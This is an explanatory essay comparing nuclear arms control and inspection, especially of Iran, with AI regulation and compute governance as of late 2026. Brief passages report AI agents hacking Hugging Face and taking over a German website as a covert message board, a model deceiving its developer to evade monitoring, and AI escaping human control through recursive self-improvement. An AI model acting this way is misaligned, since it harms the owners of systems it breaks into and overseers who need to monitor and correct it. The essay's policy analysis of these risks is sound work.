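As an NPT member, Iran must accept inspections. Under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, it also limited its uranium enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the level power reactors need, and in 2021 it stopped applying the protocol.

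In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attacks began a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. In its last estimate before the attacks ended, the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Little of the separation work remains at that level. A plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach weapon-grade, and it has removed about 988 of them by the time it reaches 60 per cent.

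Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then. The strikes wrecked its three known working enrichment plants, but the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stockpile for 17 months. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged more nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors did visit the undamaged Bushehr power station in September, but its fuel is enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

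The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they left inspectors knowing much less about the uranium it already had. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack again, but it promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran has a real security worry, since inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose targets, but neither the treaty nor its safeguards agreement lets it suspend inspections for that reason.

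On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The inspectors followed much the same procedure both times, but in 2006 the permanent members were willing to act together.

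Iran has not left the treaty. Its government said in November that it had not suspended its commitments, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026). Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill in September. On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) quoted the head of parliament's national security committee as ready to pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decide. Iran would then have to give three months' notice, but inspectors are already shut out of the most important sites, so other governments might learn little more about its uranium in that time.

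## Would AI rules still be worth having if they came late?

Nuclear rules took effect anywhere from months to a decade or more after the failures that prompted them. As of December 2026, a few AI rules bind companies, and most of these rules are about disclosure. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the laws that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model are still proposals.

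### AI law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order them to withdraw a model. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

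The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that these developers were already writing such plans voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety plans as an emerging consensus in American and international rules.

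The two state laws also require companies to report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that some incidents count only if they have caused death, injury or property loss. But a model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can also count, so companies could report such an incident before anyone is hurt.

Three federal proposals would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

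| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | A licence that a company needs before it releases a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but without binding safety standards |

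The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

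None of the three is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The White House and the states can move faster. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although a president can drop such a demand more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. In California, a report commissioned by the governor recommended on 18 November that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*,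 think a law along these lines could pass early next year.

International efforts are further behind. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is a pledge, so rules would still lag behind AI even if every country and company had signed it.

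### Eighteen months is five doublings

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks their progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, up from about one hour in March 2025.

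If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times, or grow 32-fold, in the 18 months between the passage of the SAFE AI Act and the start of most of its measures. If Congress took six months to pass the act, the total wait would be two years and the growth about 100-fold.

These figures illustrate the pace of change and are not a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and METR already finds today's much shorter horizons hard to measure. The trend could slow if developers ran short of chips or money, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The recent growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, which would mean about 19-fold growth in 18 months rather than 32-fold. Time horizons also don't measure danger, since a model that can do a month of programming is not necessarily 30 times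 as dangerous as one that can do a day's.

The table applies METR's rate to some old and new legal lead times. The rows cover different stages of law-making, so they show only how much could change during each stage.

| Step | Time | Growth at one doubling per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original FRONTIER Act, from discussion draft to introduced bill | 7 weeks | 1.4-fold |
| Nuclear accident convention, from Chernobyl to entry into force | 6 months | 3-fold |
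| UN framework on AI, if governments meet the deadline | 12 months | 10-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 18 months | 32-fold |
| NPT, from first signatures to entry into force | 20 months | 48-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | About 2,000-fold |

Delay affects some kinds of rule more than others. A power to halt a dangerous model is still useful after several doublings, but a detailed definition can go out of date almost at once. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill from the summer of 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another to correct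 the threshold.

### What would count as the threshold for AI

The Trinity test happened at a known time, and after Hiroshima nobody could seriously doubt that the bomb worked. AI has no equivalent date. Historians could treat the arrival of transformative AI as the threshold, but lawmakers could not, because the size of such a change becomes clear only after much of it has happened.

Recursive self-improvement would be a more practical threshold because testers could check whether a system can do it. But it would probably happen first inside a company, and outsiders might not learn of it for some time. The SAFE AI Act would address this by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

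A lawmaker could also set a separate threshold for each danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. AI has arguably already crossed the threshold for large-scale AI-assisted hacking, and a federal statute on that danger would be about eight months late. There is still time for an early rule on systems that humans could no longer control.

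Rules can still come before or after an AI capability even if AI improves gradually, because a capability that rises slowly still passes any given level at some point. People may disagree about when, but that matters only if the disagreement is large compared with the time between the capability and the rule. The NPT came almost 25 years after Trinity, so it would still count as late if historians disagreed about the bomb's date by a year. An AI law passed six months after one estimate of when a threshold was crossed could be early or late, depending on which estimate is right.

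Without a clear date, it is also harder for people to agree that the time to act has come. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a similar disagreement in 1939. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord finds the same split among AI researchers. Those who build the systems tend to call it conservative to expect slow progress, while those who work on safety call it conservative to expect fast progress. Both groups can honestly claim to be cautious and still disagree about whether a rule is needed yet.

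One solution is to write the threshold into the rule. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", which take effect only under a specified condition, such as a model passing a particular test. Lawmakers could then agree on the rule without agreeing on when it will be needed. They would still need a reliable test and a way to stop companies from withholding the results.

### The case for late rules

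When the first company or country crosses a dangerous threshold in AI, most others will not yet have crossed it. The NPT worked best among states that did not yet have a bomb, and an AI law could work in a similar way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If one of them crossed the threshold first, a law passed soon afterwards would still restrain the others, along with anyone who came later.

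Ord's dates for nuclear technology support this. The second country to build a fission bomb did so four years after the first, and for the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile the gap was only about a year. But the fifth country came 19 years after the first for the fission bomb, 16 for the hydrogen bomb and 26 for the missile. Rules that came too late for the leading countries could still reach most others before they had the technology. DeepSeek's progress suggests that the gaps in AI may be much shorter, which would leave late rules less time to work.

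AI developers also replace their models often, so a licensing law that comes too late for one model will still cover the next. If later models are more dangerous, the law will be in force when it matters most. Nuclear weapons also advanced in steps, and a ban on hydrogen bombs in 1951 would have come after the Trinity test but before that more powerful weapon existed.

A shock can make governments accept rules they would have rejected before, as Hiroshima did for the international ownership of uranium mines. There are signs of this in AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the Mythos announcement, especially among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. The original FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast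 for Congress on any subject. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) named three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Some people in the industry expect only a much bigger shock would be enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reported in a Guardian column that one unnamed chief executive of an AI company expected no serious regulation before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Others share part of this view. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted in November, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would change the politics very quickly.

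Chernobyl is a less encouraging example than the executive's remark suggests, because the convention on reactor safety took ten years and has no inspectors.

The smaller shocks of 2026 have so far led to stronger proposals but no federal statute. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists several incidents that had become public by early September. A swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and others had broken into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. The Senate was in recess at the time. Later that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the alarm led Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to press for a vote on their AI bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three AI bills in the Senate and no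 timetable for a vote on any of them.

After a bigger shock, governments would have existing work to build on, just as the experts who met after Chernobyl already had guidelines. Congress now has three detailed proposals, and several governments have agencies that test AI models, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Such an agency's staff and equipment limit how much it could do at short notice. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. The institute thinks that, because there are so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new private industry of assessors.

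Waiting can also produce better rules, because lawmakers know more about the technology by then. Winter and Bullock argue that detailed regulation of nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them would probably have been foolish. Their example of a rule that came too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules early, but a general power to stop dangerous projects is less likely to become obsolete.

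### Harm that a later law cannot undo

The case for late rules assumes that somebody can still enforce them after the technology goes wrong. A nuclear bomb does nothing until a person orders its use, apart from the accidents and misunderstandings of the Cold War. AI agents take many actions without asking permission for each one. The agents that took over the German website did limited harm, but a more capable system could do much more before anyone noticed. Hashim and colleagues warn that recursive self-improvement could remove AI from human control. If that happened, companies could no longer obey a law passed afterward.

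Copying creates a similar problem without any loss of control. The *weights* of a model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. If a foreign government or a criminal group has stolen the weights, a later law cannot get every copy back. Nuclear rules had an advantage here because governments could dismantle warheads and dilute the uranium. They have scrapped most of the weapons that existed in 1986.

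Late rules have worked on other dangerous technologies when the damage was reversible. Winter and Bullock mention the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons after they had depleted the ozone layer. The layer is recovering because the chemicals slowly break down once people stop releasing them. Many of AI's harms may also be reversible. A government can compensate fraud victims or repair a hacked network, and a late rule against such misuse would still prevent future cases.

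Even the bomb posed one risk that no late rule could have addressed. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. He wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. If he had been right, the first test would have killed everyone, and no government would have survived to write the NPT.

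Teller and his colleagues did further calculations and correctly concluded that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. But no rule required them to be sure, wartime secrecy meant that no outsider checked their work, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to succeed. Ord thinks a second team should have analysed the problem independently, and another should have looked for the strongest reasons to stop. He points out that scientists at the same laboratory later badly miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo test, although they had more time and knew more about fusion.

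How much an 18-month wait matters therefore depends on how soon an irreversible step might come. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at about one-third within a year if development continued on its current course. If the risk were the same every month, that would imply a chance of about 46 per cent within 18 months. A one-third chance over ten years would imply about 6 per cent. These are chances of superintelligence arriving, not of a disaster. But on Christiano's estimate, superintelligence is almost as likely as not to arrive before most of the SAFE AI Act applies, even if Congress passed the law tomorrow. The act's emergency halting power therefore matters more than its brief mention in most summaries suggests, because it is the part that might apply in time.

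### Only survivors write the history

The nuclear example also looks safer than it was, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone before there were treaties, nobody would be left to study it. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low.

The Goldsboro crash and the confrontation with submarine B-59 are better evidence of the danger of those years than the absence of a war, because people survive such events whether the overall risk is high or low. The incidents with OpenAI's agents are useful for the same reason. But governments can learn from such incidents only if they hear about them. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German website for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

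People may also choose the nuclear comparison because it has a reassuring ending. A technology that had destroyed its inventors' society would not be available as a precedent. Lawmakers therefore cannot learn from the nuclear record how much delay is safe. The same problem weakens the argument that early rules are unnecessary because humanity survived, but it does not prove that late AI rules would fail.

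### Preparing now and deciding later

Winter and Bullock propose a way to avoid choosing between early and late rules. Governments would build the ability to regulate now, but put off most restrictions until the need was clear. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
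- Building institutions that can provide the oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock expect governments to miss the best time to act if they wait until the risks are unmistakable before hiring experts and setting up secure channels for information. But if governments write detailed restrictions now, they may guess wrong and then find the rules hard to change. So they should start with measures that would be useful in almost any future.

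One such measure would require companies to report safety tests and security precautions to the federal government. The Biden administration proposed a rule like this, which, according to the essay, would mean about five companies each sending an email every few months. The proposal lapsed after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits, and legal protection for employees who warn the government about serious dangers even when their company has broken no law. They also want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more funding; Britain's equivalent has about ten times as much.

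Several of their proposals are meant to save time in an emergency. A "reserve corps" of experts from private companies could advise the government at short notice. An agency could update the legal definition of a frontier model, so that a change like DeepSeek's would not require a new statute. Better security would make model weights harder to steal and leave governments with more control over them.

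The plan is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost, since even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. But the same reasoning would justify almost any policy with a small chance of helping, including the strict licensing they oppose. They avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as serious and public spending as trivial, but someone who thinks the dangers are greater could weigh the two differently.

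Critics might also say that a government with strong powers will be tempted to use them too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that reports, tests and whistleblower protection are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They worry more about governments abusing AI powers. In their view, the US Department of War appeared to be using emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute. They therefore do not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers, even though these are the quickest response to a dangerous system.

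Under this plan, reports and experts would help an official recognise a dangerous model, but the official would still need a legal power to stop it. The SAFE AI Act's halting power could be used almost immediately, but it is close to the kind of authority Winter and Bullock are wary of creating. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a court approved it. Without that power, the government would have to rely on Congress to act during the emergency, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in all of 2023.

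Another difficulty is deciding when to move from preparing to regulating. The essay recommends regulation once the need is clear, but its warning about institutions also applies to restrictions. If the first clear evidence of danger were an irreversible accident, even a well-prepared government would be too late. The proposal works best if the danger grows slowly enough to produce clear warnings, and if governments agree beforehand which warnings require action.

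A group of companies cannot force a competitor to follow its standards, which is a problem for the view some people hold that it would be enough for companies or independent bodies to set the standards. Winter and Bullock agree that such bodies could be more flexible than government agencies, but even the main proposals for private regulation include a government office to supervise the private regulators.

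The nuclear record mostly supports the case for preparation, although expertise alone did not stop the Atomic Energy Commission from playing down safety problems.

Winter and Bullock also argue that their measures are more politically realistic than strict regulation. They were right that a treaty banning frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres had no immediate prospect of becoming law. But they wrote in April 2026, and by December members of Congress had proposed licensing and limits on the speed of AI progress. Even if these proposals fail, lawmakers are now willing to consider more than Winter and Bullock expected, so their measures could be a first step rather than the most anyone can hope for.

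### Why safety research cannot wait for the last moment

Some people have suggested that developers should first make AI more powerful and leave most technical safety research until just before it reaches general intelligence, so that they know what kind of system they have to control. Ord argues against this because the leading developer is unlikely to have enough time for the research by then.

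The argument draws on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and its British predecessor. In July 1941 a British committee completed a secret report on how to build a bomb, and by September a Soviet spy had passed on a summary. Ord estimates that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak about two months to two years after a breakthrough. Rival developers would then be close behind, and a company that stopped to work on safety could quickly lose its lead. That risk would give it a strong reason to continue without the safety work.

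The Soviet Union was unusually good at spying, and sympathy for communism helped it recruit scientists. No other wartime power had comparable success. Ord accepts that this weakens the lesson, but still expects spying to be effective and hard to prevent, especially in peacetime and in private companies. Competitors also have less to steal once a product is public. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards. The release of a new AI model likewise shows competitors what is possible.

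Postponing safety research would also weaken any law that depended on it. A regulator can require a company to pass a test only if someone has invented a test that works. American regulators had this problem with emergency cooling in reactors. Congress could quickly give an AI regulator the power to block a model, but researchers might need years to learn how to tell whether the model was safe.

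## Whether computer chips can be controlled as uranium was

Regulators who cannot yet test whether an AI model is safe can still monitor what goes into making it. Nuclear inspectors similarly measured uranium and plutonium instead of trying to judge a government's intentions. Many proposals for AI treat *compute* as the equivalent of uranium, meaning the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. If chips are as easy to track as uranium, regulators will still have something to control even if AI rules arrive late.

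### Why inspectors could start late

By 1970, when the NPT entered into force, the basic physics of the bomb had been public for years. But every new bomb still needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which remained expensive and slow to make. Both materials also give off radiation, which helps inspectors track them (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

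Reactor fuel also differs measurably from bomb material. The IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in a weapon once it reaches 20 per cent uranium-235, well above the level in ordinary reactor fuel, and the 2015 deal with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025) calls this difference a happy accident, since the Manhattan Project's scientists probably did not foresee that it would help later inspectors.

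The difference between reactor-grade and weapons-grade uranium helped inspectors less than the essay suggests, because the same centrifuges can make both. Inspectors could recognise weapons-grade uranium when they found it, but they still had to watch the enrichment plants.

### What chips have in common with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class used to train models like GPT-4. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. A chip's owner can also stop other people from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

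The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for those chips. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

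Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The comparison starts to fail with the trained model, which would correspond to enriched uranium.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs visible to outsiders | Radiation, stray particles, large plants | Large buildings and heavy power use | Almost none |
| Sign of danger | Enrichment level | Amount of computation, a rough guide | Results of tests on the model |
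| Amount needed for a given result | Kilograms, as in 1945 | Falls as training methods improve | One copy |
| Cost of making another | Very high | High | Almost nothing |

Chips are not radioactive, so the detectors that find nuclear material at ports cannot find them. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. AI also has no equivalent of the 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but that threshold measures computation rather than capability, and companies often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

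The biggest difference is that copied model weights are a finished product, while a stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material. The need for fissile material is one reason nuclear secrets leaked without producing dozens of nuclear states. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so anyone who obtains stolen or published weights can skip training, the stage that chip controls restrict most effectively. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to this, and they treat it as a reason to act before the weights of dangerous models become widely available.

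### An agency and a treaty for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. Each government would first require its companies to declare their largest planned training runs, security precautions, big data centres and safety test results. An International AI Agency would then check that national rules met a common standard, and would eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. As with the NPT, countries would accept inspection in return for technology.

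Every advanced chip would have a unique ID in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample to confirm that the chips were still where their owners said. Auditors could also send a chip a mathematical challenge with a short deadline. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would not learn what it was calculating.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and proposes a "pause button" that would use limits in the hardware to stop any training run above a threshold. It cites two figures from regulatory proposals: a cluster of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations a second and a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the training limit in about 28 hours. Inspectors would therefore need to know how long the chips had worked on the same model, as well as how many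 chips there were.

A chip could enforce a rule by slowing down or stopping unless a regulator renewed its licence. Sastry and colleagues discuss this idea and also discuss requiring several parties to approve a training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. They call such mechanisms speculative and warn that a hacker or an oppressive government could misuse an off switch for the world's computers.

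LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, object that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield's plan partly meets this objection because it starts with domestic rules. But based on the nuclear precedent, Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades, and METR's measurements suggest that AI capabilities change greatly within a single year.

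Other critics accept the need for inspectors but doubt that the IAEA is the right model. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new body based on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has more experience of working with private industry. The new body would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing for anomalies, and a large enough anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically. The trigger would be automatic because governments rarely demand an inspection of a country with a powerful protector. This would help inspections begin, but North Korea and Iran show that the harder problem can come after inspectors report a violation, when the Security Council cannot agree on a response.

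The threat of withholding chips also works only on countries that cannot make their own. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China had about 15 per cent. The United States would hardly fear an embargo on chips its own companies design, and American export controls have given China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. A Secure Chips Agreement might therefore bind most other countries but leave the United States and China to negotiate their own agreement, as the NPT did with the superpowers.

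### Why thorough inspection can prevent a deal

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for this, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see where the country is weak. A deal has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack.

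Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that might catch it. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal without inspectors can hold when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, G is the value of becoming armed compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

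If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds if the rival has at least a 44 per cent chance of detection. If satellites and spies provide a 50 per cent chance, the deal holds without inspectors. If they provide only 20 per cent, the deal depends on inspectors, and it fails if what the inspectors learn makes attacking more attractive to their government than keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

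Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even when it had no weapons to hide, because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which foreign spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited what they could monitor from outside, such as the missile silos in the 1972 agreement.

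Three contests are too few to show that the problem is universal, although they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in two centuries. Careful procedures can also ease the problem. Under New START, according to Baker, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

### A US-Chinese agreement to declare training runs

AI data centres fall between two older technologies compared in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), missile silos and fermenters. A missile silo is easy to see and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research team and an intelligence agency.

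Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each country would get warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Declaring training runs is a smaller concession than accepting a limit on capabilities, so it might be easier to obtain.

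Even these records could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. A better AI system could later work out a laboratory's schedule from years of data that had seemed dull. A government that feared this would hand over less, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, as American critics of a test ban did in the 1960s. Those demands would increase the fear of spying again.

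Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system would separate whether a country is complying from everything else the data might reveal, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had kept. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined government, but some of the technology exists. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data.

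Better cryptography would not help if one country expected to win outright. Daley assumes that neither side thinks a small lead will give it a lasting monopoly. A leading country that did think so would gain by hiding its progress, and in 1946 American officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to make concessions. An inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model is also too late to prevent anything, so Daley wants monitoring during training and penalties that both sides have agreed on in advance.

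### Technical work before there is a deal

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises people working on AI to distinguish two kinds of nuclear inspection that they often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under an arms-control treaty, rival governments check each other's weapons. Belfield's agency resembles the IAEA, while Daley's agreement is arms control. An audit that is good enough for a company, which its government can fine or prosecute, may be far too weak to catch a government hiding its own training run.

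Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle, but they recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The nuclear record gives this advice some support. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. An international group of scientists also spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though Daley points out that AI researchers do not have that long.

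Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could verify rules on very large training runs. The strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, and each grew out of a weaker one. Baker advises developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with an incomplete system whose powers governments can easily extend. The IAEA relied on existing powers of this kind when it ruled quickly on special inspections after the discovery in Iraq.

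The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that verification of AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. It would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to run the sensitive calculations. The report is much less hopeful about small devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* reviews 24 of the agency's methods to see which might apply to AI. But nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes technical demonstrations as still at a very early stage and short of people and money. A government that wanted to sign Daley's agreement now would have no proven verification system to include in it.

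### Whether the control point is weakening

Since 2022, American export rules have tested how well a government can withhold chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Leading developers use tens of thousands, so one such network could not supply a frontier project, but several might.

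DeepSeek built R1, its leading model in January 2025, despite the export rules. Gomes concludes that such rules cannot by themselves prevent highly capable models from appearing. That seems right, but the rules may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have done more with more chips.

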